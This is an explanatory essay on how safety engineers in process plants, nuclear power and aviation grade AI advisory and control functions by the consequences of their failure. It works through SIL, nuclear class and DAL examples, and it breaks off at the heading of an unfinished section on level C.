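# Assigning assurance levels to AI functions by the consequences of their failure

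## How an assurance level is derived from the consequences of failure

An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence and rigour a control function needs before anyone may rely on it. Engineers of reactors, aircraft, cars, chemical plants and medical devices assign the grade by what would happen if the function failed. If a failure could kill many people, the designers have to meet strict reliability targets, follow restrictive rules for writing software and have independent assessors review their work. None of these requirements apply if the worst outcome is an hour of lost production. Process plants and railways grade functions by safety integrity level, aviation by development assurance level, and carmakers by automotive safety integrity level.

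AI systems are now being considered for functions of this kind. Some advise a person, who then decides. Others, known as AI agents, choose and carry out a series of actions through tools. The grading methods predate both kinds of system, and their allowance for a person who can check or override the machine is the hardest part to apply to AI.

The most general scheme is IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the dispute that led to it. In the 1980s, programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays, and many engineers doubted that software should be used in safety functions. They found it opaque, hard to verify and too easy to change, and they worried that faults could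 stay hidden for years. The industry decided to allow software if it was developed with rigour that matched the risk. Nuclear plants, process plants, railways, cars and medical devices now have their own related standards.

### From a function to its level

The method starts with a function, a task that a system performs for a stated purpose. IEC (2004), in its basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The assurance level is a separate requirement that specifies how certain it must be that this happens.

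Equipment takes the assurance level of the function it performs. If it performs several functions, the highest of their levels applies to all of it, unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. This rule would apply to a language model that drafted shift reports and also recommended valve settings in a safety function.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats the control system as a black box when deriving its level, so an AI system gets a level in the same way as any other controller, whatever it contains. Only the rules for proving the level may differ. Braband works for the train builder Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland, so both know the standard from having to apply it.

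Next, the analyst lists the ways in which the function can fail. Process engineers usually do this in a hazard and operability study, a workshop that goes through a plant section by section and combines quantities such as pressure and flow with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Three sorts of failure matter for AI:

- loss of the function, as when pressure rises and the shutdown never comes;
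- unwanted action, as when a valve closes for no reason and itself causes the pressure to rise;
- misleading output, a wrong answer that looks right, such as a steady reading from a stuck sensor.

People can often work around a function that has visibly stopped working, but they have no reason to try when it produces a plausible wrong number. IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction for hardware. Lundteigen explains that a dangerous fault can count towards the safe share of a device's failures only if the device detects it and someone deals with it in time.

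Who acts on the output also matters. An actuating function changes the controlled system without a person acting first, while an advisory function produces information or a recommendation that has no effect until a person acts on it. Some arrangements fall in between. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) uses a scale from Europe's aviation regulator that runs from assistance, through collaboration, to autonomous operation, and includes set-ups in which the machine performs the task while a person monitors.

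For each failure, the analyst then finds the worst credible outcome and rates its severity on the scheme's own scale. One scale that Lundteigen prints runs from 1, for minor injuries, to 5, for multiple deaths and the loss of the whole facility. In IEC 61508, the level also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and how often the owner, the regulator or society will tolerate the accident. In the blade example, the harm could be a bruise or an amputated hand, and workers may lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

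The required risk reduction is the gap between the accident rate without protection and the tolerable rate. Part of it may come from protection layers, independent safeguards that can each stop the accident sequence if the others fail. Analysts usually account for these layers with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a table in which they multiply the frequency of the triggering event by the failure probability of each layer. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a process-safety consultancy, says a layer must be independent of the triggering event and of the other layers, able to do its job in time, maintained, and validated at the failure probability the analyst claims for it.

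Plants can fail the test of independence without noticing. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a bulletin from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a unit that overflowed with gasoline because its overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system and failed with it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

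People can also be layers. An analyst who expects someone to notice a failure and correct it in time may lower the assurance level, and this reduction is called human credit. Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies grant no human credit, partly because the rate of human error at a particular site is hard to estimate and measure.

The new function must provide the remaining risk reduction. A function that faces a demand less than once a year on average is measured by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and one in frequent or continuous use by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands on these measures. Lundteigen gives the bands as follows.

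| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Meaning | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails at most 1 time in 10 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fails at most 1 time in 100 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

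A function that needs less than SIL 1 falls outside the standard. Some industries refuse to plan for SIL 4, the highest level, because they doubt that anyone can build and run a function that meets it, though railway signalling relies on such functions.

### The level needed and the level reached

Engineers use "SIL" for both the level a function needs and the level its designers have shown it meets, which causes much confusion. The hazard analysis determines the required level before anyone has chosen a product. A controller's certificate is evidence about the product, and it cannot establish which level a function in the buyer's plant requires.

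To show that a function reaches its level, the designers calculate its failure probability from sensor to valve. They must also satisfy rules that do not depend on the calculation, because optimistic failure data can make almost any design look good. One rule sets a minimum level of redundancy. For example, a programmable device may be too complex for anyone to know all its failure modes. If between 60% and 90% of its failures are safe or detected, a single channel of such devices can reach SIL 1, but SIL 2 needs a second channel so that one dangerous fault does not disable the function.

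Software and specification errors need another approach. They cause systematic failures, which only a change of design or procedure can remove, and IEC (2003), in its standard for process plants, notes that integrity against such failures usually cannot be quantified. The level therefore also sets requirements for programming languages, tools, verification and staff competence. After start-up, plant owners have to record failures, recalculate the PFD from them and, if it has risen above the required value, test more often or replace equipment. The required level stays the same unless the plant or its hazards change.

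AI fits badly into this part of the method. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) lists the properties that AI may put at risk: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify. Lundteigen reads the edition as not permitting AI at all, but Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, not AI that performs the control task itself. They would accept the latter as a statistical model and count its error rate towards the random failures that the SIL allows. The assessor would have to be able to examine the model's theory, since a proof from operating experience alone takes millions of failure-free hours even at SIL 1. A 2024 technical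 report from ISO and IEC sets out some possible approaches, and committees are turning it into a standard.

### A pressure vessel with an alarm

Suppose that a vessel in a chemical plant has an overpressure event once every five years (0.2 a year), and that its owner will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 100,000 years. A mechanical relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. An operator who gets a high-pressure alarm fails to bring the pressure down 1 time in 10. The owner wants to add an automatic shutdown and needs to know how reliable it has to be. These numbers are illustrative, though Lundteigen gives the tolerable rate as typical for a single hazardous event on an offshore installation.

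Without the shutdown, the accident rate is

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year,

or once in 5,000 years. That is twenty times too often, so the shutdown may fail on at most 1 demand in 20, a PFD of 0.05. This lies in the SIL 1 band.

Without credit for the operator, the rate becomes 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years, and the shutdown needs a PFD of 0.005 or less, which is SIL 2. This is one level higher than with the credit, and with the programmable devices described above, the owner has to buy a second channel to reach it. If the shutdown logic were a learned model, the change would also raise it to a level at which IEC 61508 recommends against AI.

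In practice, a factor of ten is about the most risk reduction that can be claimed for an operator. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sorts alarms by the risk reduction that a plant claims for them. An alarm and its operator count as a low-integrity function if the claim is a factor of ten or less. If the plant claims more, HSE classifies them together as a safety instrumented system, and the process-industry standard applies to the whole system, including the operator. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the same figure. It presents a tool that tests whether an alarm response deserves even one credit, a failure probability of 0.1, and does not cover claims of two credits. Lundteigen gives the same limit for the ordinary control system, arguing that a system built without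 safety rules cannot be claimed to be more reliable than the weakest function built with them.

Ten is an upper limit, and many alarms get less credit. According to HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, HSE would reject the claim altogether if the operator depends on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, has to use the same valve as another protection layer, or has other demands on their time. In an analysis of a tank system, Process Improvement Institute (2026) gives one low-level alarm no credit because the alarm is part of the cause of the accident. It says another alarm might get credit because it uses separate safety transmitters and leaves the operator more than 60 minutes to switch tanks, and it calls for the response to be written into a troubleshooting guide.

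### An AI advisor between the alarm and the operator

If an AI advisor is added to the vessel's control room, it reads the plant data when the alarm sounds, diagnoses the cause and recommends what to do, and the operator decides. The vessel, the relief valve and the tolerable accident rate stay the same. But the operator's 1 in 10 was estimated for someone reading the instruments unaided, which the operator no longer does.

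Lundteigen has a fire example that shows how to handle this. If the fire detector works, firefighters put out the fire nine times in ten. If it fails, their chances are even. The firefighters' failure probability is conditional on what the detector did, and the analyst has to follow both branches. Applied to the operator, with *a* for the probability that the advisor misleads on a given alarm, the sum is:

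operator layer fails = (1 − *a*) × (failure with sound advice) + *a* × (failure with misleading advice).

Suppose the advisor misleads the operator on 5 alarms in 100, and the operator still fails 1 time in 10 when the advice is sound but 1 time in 2 when it is misleading. The layer then fails with a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12. An analyst using exact figures would lower the shutdown's required PFD from 0.05 to about 0.042, which is still in SIL 1. An analyst who grants credit only in whole factors of ten would no longer credit the operator, because 0.12 is above 0.1, and the shutdown would have to meet SIL 2 again.

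The example so far has assumed, pessimistically, that the advisor doesn't help even when it is right. Suppose instead that sound advice cuts the operator's failures to 1 in 50. With the same 5% of misleading advice, the layer fails with a probability of 0.044, less than half the original figure. The owner gains safety but can claim little credit for it, because claiming more than a factor of ten would bring the advisor, the alarm and the operator under the full standard as one system. The gain also depends on operators continuing to question the advice. If they come to follow every recommendation, they will fail whenever the advice is misleading, and the owner can still claim the factor of ten only if the advisor misleads on fewer than about 8 alarms in 100. If they catch half of the misleading recommendations, that limit rises to about 17 in 100.

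The calculation leaves out shared faults. An advisor that takes its data from the ordinary control system and shows its recommendation on the same screens leaves the operator dependent on that system's sensors and display. This is one of HSL's grounds for rejecting the claim, and the plant could lose the credit because of it, however good the model is. If the advisor also reads the pressure transmitter that triggers the automatic shutdown, one stuck transmitter can both disable the shutdown and mislead the operator, so multiplying their failure probabilities is no longer valid.

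### Whether an advisory function needs a level at all

Braband and Schäbe say that nursing robots and autonomous driving would need a SIL. For assistance systems, they say "normally no SIL if a human can always override the system". The IEC's overview of its own standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), suggests otherwise. It lists "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety" as an example of a safety-related system, alongside emergency shutdowns and fly-by-wire flight controls.

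There is a good case for the first reading. The analyst derives a level from the consequences of failure after allowing for other protection, which includes a person who stands between the advice and the valve. If that person reliably stops bad advice, the advice has no dangerous consequence to grade. The usual limit on human credit also supports this reading. As long as a plant claims no more than a tenfold risk reduction for the alarm, the advisor and the operator together, the claim stays below SIL 1 and IEC 61508 does not apply to it. Lundteigen's own definition of functional safety, deliberately narrower than the standard's, also excludes systems that contribute only indirectly. Braband and Schäbe qualify their position with "normally" and require a hazard analysis in every case, if only to establish that no SIL is necessary.

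The second reading depends on where the system's boundary lies. IEC defines a safety-related system as everything the safety function needs, from the sensor to the final actuator, "including any critical actions of a human operator". Its process standard also states that a person can be part of a system. On this reading, the system to be graded includes the operator and whatever shapes the operator's decision. The power to override does not protect against a misleading output that the operator has no reason to doubt. The text has limited authority, because it comes from an introductory technical report that gives examples, and the example covers only tools whose errors do affect safety. A tool on that list could still need less than SIL 1.

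So the two readings can agree about many systems, but they differ on advice that can start an accident. The vessel's advisor, for example, might also make recommendations during normal running, some of which would raise the pressure dangerously if the operator followed them. The operator's response to the alarm earns no credit for these events, because the person who has to correct the mistake has just made it on the machine's advice. If the shutdown has a PFD of 0.02, well inside SIL 1, the original overpressure events use up 4 of the 10 millionths of an accident that the owner tolerates each year. The remaining 6 millionths allow bad advice to cause up to 0.03 overpressure events a year, or about one every 33 years.

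If operators carry out every bad recommendation, the advisor may issue at most about 3.4 of them per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band for a function in continuous use. If they reject nine out of ten, it may issue ten times as many, and its requirement falls below SIL 1, the lowest level. The software and plant are the same in both cases, and the operators are equally free to override the advice, but Braband and Schäbe's rule holds only in the second. Being free to override helps only if operators notice that the advice is wrong, trust their own judgement over it and act in time. Only trials with real operators can show how often they do.

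## A nuclear plant: an AI advisor in the control room

Nuclear engineers would grade an advisor like the one in the pressure-vessel example somewhat differently. They start from a list of accidents that the plant must withstand, ask how bad each would become if a given function failed, and use probabilities mainly to check the result. They call a function's grade its category, and the grade of the equipment that performs it a class.

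### Categories for functions, classes for equipment

*Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-30), a 2014 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), starts with three things a reactor must always do: control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material. Designers list the functions needed for these tasks and rate the severity of each function's failure. Severity is high if the failure could release more radioactive material than the regulator accepts for a design basis accident, which is one the plant is designed to withstand. It is medium if the release would exceed the limits for disturbances expected at least once in the plant's lifetime, and low if the worst result is an excessive radiation dose to workers.

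The category also depends on when the plant needs the function. After an accident, the reactor must first reach a controlled state, for example by shutting down and removing the remaining heat. This phase relies mainly on automatic or very fast action. The reactor must then reach a safe state that it can hold for a long time, which may involve lowering the pressure and connecting a long-term cooling system. If failure would have high severity, a function needed for the controlled state goes into the top category, and one needed for the safe state goes into the second category. Advice to operators is more likely to matter in the later phase.

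IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2020), the fourth edition of the standard IEC 61226, applies this approach to instrumentation, control and electrical power. It names the categories A, B and C and does not categorise functions with no direct safety role. *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, briefly defines the three categories and links each class of equipment to a failure probability. The software standards in the last column are IEC's.

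| Category | Role of the function | Class of the main equipment | Probability of failure on demand | Software standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | principal role in nuclear safety | 1 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | IEC 60880 |
| B | significant contribution | 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | IEC 62138 |
| C | any other contribution | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | IEC 62138 |

Class 3 therefore covers the same band as SIL 1, class 2 covers the same band as SIL 2, and class 1 spans SIL 3 and SIL 4. Class 1 systems must also keep working after any single random failure. The class governs design, manufacture, installation, testing and maintenance. ONR prefers nuclear codes for all three classes, but accepts that a plant may be able to justify an ordinary industrial standard, particularly for class 3.

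As under IEC 61508, equipment that performs several functions takes the class of the most important one. IEC points out that programmable systems often perform many functions at once, and a general-purpose AI model would be an extreme case. SSG-30 also requires a barrier wherever lower-class equipment connects to higher-class equipment. If an advisor reads data from the reactor protection system, an optical isolator or similar device must stop faults in the advisor from reaching the protection system, and the device must meet the protection system's class.

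The isolator blocks electrical and data faults, but wrong advice can still reach a safety function through the operator. The basic severity test can miss this because it covers only a function that fails to respond, not one that gives a misleading output. Another rule in the IAEA's guide fills part of this gap. Under that rule, equipment that performs no categorised function still needs an appropriate class if its failure could harm a categorised function and the design cannot rule this out. The rule does not mention advice, but ONR expects plants to classify the human actions that safety depends on by a method similar to the one for equipment. It is therefore reasonable to extend the rule to anything that could lead an operator to take the wrong action.

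### How three regulators sort AI systems

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) have begun to discuss AI in similar terms in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and any future rules would go through each agency's usual process. One regulator's acceptance of an AI system would not bind the other two.

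The paper sorts AI systems into four regions along two axes, the significance of an AI failure for safety or security and the amount of AI autonomy. Autonomy ranges from systems that help a person decide to systems that decide for themselves, either with a person supervising or with little or no human intervention.

| | A person decides with the AI's help | The AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one | Region two |
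| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three | Region four |

Plants may have more flexibility in region one. In region two, people have less time to step in, and the plant has to maintain the model and control changes to it to keep its performance from declining. Region four includes control and protection algorithms that an AI has optimised. There, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to limit the damage when it does not.

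Most advisors that could affect safety seem to belong in region three. The paper's examples are systems that help people design or maintain safety equipment. Someone can check the output before anyone acts on it, but an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety, so CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call for a robust verification process for every output. The plant needs a check that would catch an error, as well as the time to carry it out. The three regulators also mention common-cause failure if several reactors use the same AI system.

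An adequate check depends on the kind of error a tool can make. The regulators ask whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether its output can be verified another way. If an AI model designs a pipe support, an engineer can find a mistake by recalculating the loads. If the model examines a thousand weld images and reports no cracks, rereading the report will not reveal one it missed. The engineer has to go back to the images, or at least to a well-chosen sample of them, which takes up much of the time the model saved.

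The boundary with region four also depends on time, because in region four a person may be technically able to verify the output but not within a reasonable time. A control-room advisor may therefore be in region three during a slow loss of cooling and, in practice, in region four during a fast accident, even though the operator presses the button in both. The two-axis chart cannot show a system that moves between regions. A plant could classify the advisor separately for each kind of event and apply the strictest result, as the IAEA recommends for any function that serves more than one event.

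### A maintenance advisor that adds reactor trips

An AI system can affect safety even if it has no connection to a safety system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe one that analyses maintenance data from a plant's steam turbine to determine whether some maintenance can be reduced. This system could be mistaken for one with little effect on safety, because the turbine generates electricity and does not protect the reactor. But less maintenance may cause more unnecessary turbine trips. These can lead to reactor trips, or automatic shutdowns, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems.

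Suppose that a plant has one reactor trip a year and that its protection system fails on 1 demand in 100,000, the best figure in class 1. The reactor would then fail to shut down when required about once in 100,000 years. If reduced maintenance causes one more trip a year, the interval falls to 50,000 years, because the plant relies on the protection system twice as often, even though the system is as reliable as before.

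The IAEA puts functions designed to reduce the number of reactor trips in its third category, the equivalent of C. The maintenance advisor arguably belongs there too, since its mistakes would increase the number of trips. An analyst who looked only at the advisor's immediate output, a list of maintenance tasks, would probably leave it uncategorised. Human review might not help much, because an engineer could find every proposed cut reasonable, and the extra trips might take years to show up in the plant's records. A better safeguard would be to limit how much maintenance the plant may drop at once and to restore it if the trip rate rises.

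### The missing failure probability

Every class in ONR's table has a failure probability, and this is the hardest criterion for AI to meet. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC write, "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", and add that this makes it difficult to trust such a component with any level of integrity. Taken literally, this would keep AI out of even class 3 unless other equipment provides the reliability.

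Braband and Schäbe's approach to IEC 61508, by contrast, relies on a model's error rate, which anyone can measure on a set of test cases. If the cases are independent and representative, 29 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1, the upper limit of class 3. Class 2 needs about 300 such tests and class 1 about 3,000. A training simulator could supply enough tests for classes 2 and 3.

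Representative tests are hard to design because serious accidents are rare and varied, and a simulator reproduces only what its designers thought of. The regulators note that AI systems can perform poorly on inputs unlike those used in training and testing, and that earlier test results can soon become obsolete if a system keeps adapting. They conclude that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Their statement is best read as a claim about performance in real plants, where it is hard to dispute. It is too strong for a fixed model with a narrow task, because a plant could at least estimate the model's failure probability and state the conditions under which the estimate holds.

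The regulators recommend getting the reliability from the rest of the system. Conventional software can limit what the AI receives and what it may output, and an independent system can deal with the consequences if it fails. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which in many cases would not be AI. The plant could restrict an AI advisor to recommending steps from its approved procedures. This would rule out invented steps, but the advisor could still recommend an approved step at a moment when taking it would be dangerous.

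### Older displays as a precedent

Nuclear plants have long had to classify equipment that only informs people. IEC's classification covers systems that inform operating staff and enable manual actions, so an advisory function must also be classified. SSG-30 assigns the monitoring that staff need during an accident to at least its third category. IEC (2017) sets criteria for accident monitoring instruments, including those that operators need for planned actions to limit an accident.

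In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a control panel display misled the operators. A lamp went out when the control system commanded a relief valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours before the crew shut off the line. The lamp worked as its designers intended, but they had designed it to indicate the command rather than the valve's position.

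After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to install a safety parameter display system, a screen that brings the most important readings together. The screen did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, because operators still had qualified instruments. The NRC expected crews to be trained to handle accidents both with and without it. But instruments that operators needed in order to take a planned safety action that no automatic system performs had to meet the NRC's highest requirements for accident monitoring.

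The two kinds of display differ in what operators can still use if the display fails, and an AI advisor can be graded on the same basis. The displays are a weaker precedent for wrong outputs. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC observe that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their controls and compare instruments with each other. Operators cannot retrace how a neural network reached its recommendation. They can only check whether the recommendation fits the plant's condition, which takes more time and skill than comparing two gauges.

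### The advisor classified twice

The three regulators also consider an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No standard deals specifically with such a system. The regulators would expect the plant to collect the existing standards for control rooms, software and classification, find where these do not fit AI, and cover those gaps with other safeguards. They do not assign the system a category, but the rules above are enough to assign one provisionally.

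Suppose the advisor reads the plant data after an alarm and suggests which step of the emergency procedure to take next. The reactor has already shut down automatically. The operators have to connect the long-term cooling system by hand, and if they fail, the radioactive release could exceed the limits for a design basis accident. This function is for reaching a safe state, and the consequences of its failure are of high severity, so it belongs in category B.

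In one version of the control room, the operators have the written procedure, classified instruments that do not depend on the advisor, and enough time to compare both with the advisor's recommendation. They could do the job with the advisor switched off. ONR distinguishes between principal, significant, and other means of performing a function. The advisor here is one of the "other means", which get no class for a category B function. If the plant also used the advisor for a category A function, it would be in class 3.

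The plant would still have to consider whether wrong advice could make an accident worse, which can raise the class. Class 3 is the more defensible choice unless trials show that operators reliably reject wrong recommendations. This is stricter than the precedent of the safety parameter display would suggest, because the advisor recommends an action while the display only shows readings.

In the other version, the operators rely on the advisor. The plant may have removed some of the separate displays, or the crew may be out of practice at working through the procedure without the advisor. The advisor is now part of the principal means of carrying out the manual action, so it takes its class from the function and is in class 2. If the action were necessary to reach the controlled state and the severity were the same, the function would be in category A and the advisor in class 1.

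Suppose the same software gives wrong advice on 1 alarm in 50. If the operators with independent instruments catch 95% of the errors, wrong advice defeats the function on 1 alarm in 1,000, a tenth of the failures that class 2 allows, so the rest of the system can still meet its target. If the operators who rely on the advisor catch none, the function fails on 1 alarm in 50, twice the class 2 limit, even if everything else works. A better model could reduce the error rate, but the plant would then have to prove a failure probability for the AI itself, which the regulators say nobody knows how to do.

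The plant might argue for a lower class because the operators have plenty of time. The IAEA allows this if the plant can demonstrate the expected reliability, for instance by showing there is time to repair the equipment or use an alternative. ONR does not normally accept a fixed time limit as sufficient reason and expects evidence that staff could restore the function before the consequences got worse. Someone must therefore notice the advisor's error early enough to use the extra time, because a crew that believes the cooling system is already working has little reason to try to restore it.

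A plant could also move from the first version to the second without changing any equipment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may come to trust an AI system completely, at which point they stop checking its output and are no longer an effective backup. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence automation bias. SSG-30 requires plants to maintain their classifications throughout their lifetime, but a review triggered by design changes would not detect a change in the operators' habits. To keep the lower class, the plant would need regular simulator sessions in which the advisor is sometimes wrong or unavailable. If crews began to miss the errors, the plant would have to reclassify the advisor.

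## An aircraft: a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude

Aircraft designers also grade functions by what happens if they fail. Chemical plant analysts treat the operator as a separate protection layer with its own failure probability, but aviation analysts include the pilots' assumed response when they rate the severity of a failure. This largely explains why a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, developed by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, needed only the second-lowest of five assurance levels.

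### From a failure condition to a level

The analysis is a functional hazard assessment. The analyst takes each function of the aircraft, works out how it could fail in each phase of flight, and describes the effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers. The result is a list of failure conditions, with separate entries for loss of a function, such as a blank airspeed display, and misleading output, such as a plausible but wrong airspeed.

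The severity of a failure condition determines the limit on its average probability and the required development assurance level (DAL). For large aeroplanes, the classes are as follows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | B |
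| Major | much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | none | none | E |

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from accident records. Large aeroplanes once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a combined limit for all catastrophic system failures of one accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 such failure conditions, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

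The probability limit mainly concerns hardware that breaks at random. Safety assessments do not quantify the reliability of software, as EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, notes in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The DAL instead sets how rigorously software developers must work, so a DAL, unlike a SIL, has no failure probability of its own. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

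The analyst does not have to estimate how often pilots will make mistakes. EASA considers such estimates unfeasible in its guidance for large aeroplanes. If pilots can recognise the failure and the necessary action does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will act correctly. This assumption can give much more credit than the factor of ten that HSE normally allows for a plant operator. If the expected response turns a major failure condition into a minor one, the permitted probability rises a hundredfold and the DAL falls from C to D. The credit is also harder to spot afterwards because it is hidden in the severity class. Manufacturers have sometimes been wrong about what pilots would do.

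### A recommendation at level D

An airliner generally burns less fuel at high altitude, but it cannot fly as high when it is heavy. The best altitude therefore rises as the tanks empty, and also depends on wind and temperature. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests this altitude to the pilots. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

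Collins chose a function that could do little harm, so that it and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could concentrate on the evidence a neural network needs. The function got DAL D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop.

A simple hazard assessment supports this grade. If the recommendation disappears, the pilots can keep to the planned altitude. If it is too low, the aircraft burns more fuel, which the pilots can see on their gauges. If it is too high, the aircraft could approach the limit of what its wings and engines can sustain. But the flight management computer normally calculates its own maximum altitude, and in controlled airspace the crew needs clearance to climb. However, the recommendation and the maximum both depend on the aircraft's weight. If the crew enters a weight that is too low, both may be too high, so the maximum is not an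 independent check on that mistake.

Having a pilot make the decision would not by itself justify level D. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, warns more generally that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is level, also only informs the pilot. Yet US guidance treats misleading attitude on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic, because a crew in cloud may have no reason to doubt the displays until it is too late. A poor cruising altitude, by contrast, does damage slowly and is easy to correct.

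The FAA handled the case through an issue paper, a document in which it settles with an applicant how an unusual design can comply with existing rules. Collins first submitted a white paper on the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. Collins also described where the training data came from, how its engineers selected them, and which tools and settings they used for training, and supplied test results to show that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough for its task. The FAA and Collins agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the approved issue paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. It covers only the method of showing compliance and does not approve a particular product.

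The network is one software component in a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA did not reduce the evidence it required on the ground that the surrounding software could contain the network's errors. Ford, of Collins, similarly argues in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice".

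Level D also omits the two DO-178C requirements that suit a neural network least. At levels A to C, developers must trace the code to detailed requirements and measure how much of its structure the tests have exercised. Nobody can interpret the individual weights of a large network well enough to trace them to requirements. Structural coverage is easy to achieve but almost meaningless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100%. The Collins case is therefore good evidence that the ordinary grading method works for a neural network, but weak evidence that a network could meet level C.

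### Two scales that EASA keeps apart

EASA gives an AI system two separate grades. The assurance level measures how bad a failure could be. The AI level measures how much control the user hands over to the system, and Issue 02 divides it into six steps. Myklebust and colleagues take their scale from the AI level.

| AI level | What the AI does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | gathers or analyses information | full |
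| 1B | helps the user choose what to do | full |
| 2A | carries out actions that the user directs and can override | full |
| 2B | makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | partial |
| 3A | decides and acts, while the user can step in after an alert | limited |
| 3B | decides and acts without a user | none |

By these definitions, Recommended Cruise Level belongs at 1B, and FOR-DEC AI seems to belong there too. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI as a product that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós, says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. That helps determine the product's AI level, but its assurance level depends on which decisions the crew uses it for. A mistake is much more dangerous when choosing between two airports with a fire on board than when choosing a cruising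 altitude.

EASA says that the two scales are largely independent and that a level 1A application could be safety critical. This conflicts with Braband and Schäbe's rule that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. They infer the severity of a failure from how work is divided between the human and the system, which EASA's scheme is designed to avoid.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* illustrates the independence of assurance level from automation level at the top of the scale, DAL A. In this FAA-sponsored report, which is not FAA policy, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate its position and heading from camera images, and the flight management system and autopilot act on the estimates.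 One version lets a person override the system (level 2), and another involves no person (level 3B). The researchers assume DAL A for the whole application, so the option to override does not lower the assurance level.

EASA uses both scales to decide what an applicant must do. A higher assurance level makes more of EASA's objectives mandatory and requires independent people to confirm that some of them are met, while a higher AI level adds objectives that mostly concern the division of work between people and machine. The AI level reflects the most the system can do and stays fixed in operation. An applicant who is unsure between two levels must assume the higher one. EASA also warns against dividing a system into very small functions, because this can make it look more autonomous than it is. A warning display is not a level 3 system just because its image-recognition step runs without supervision.

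### The limit at level C

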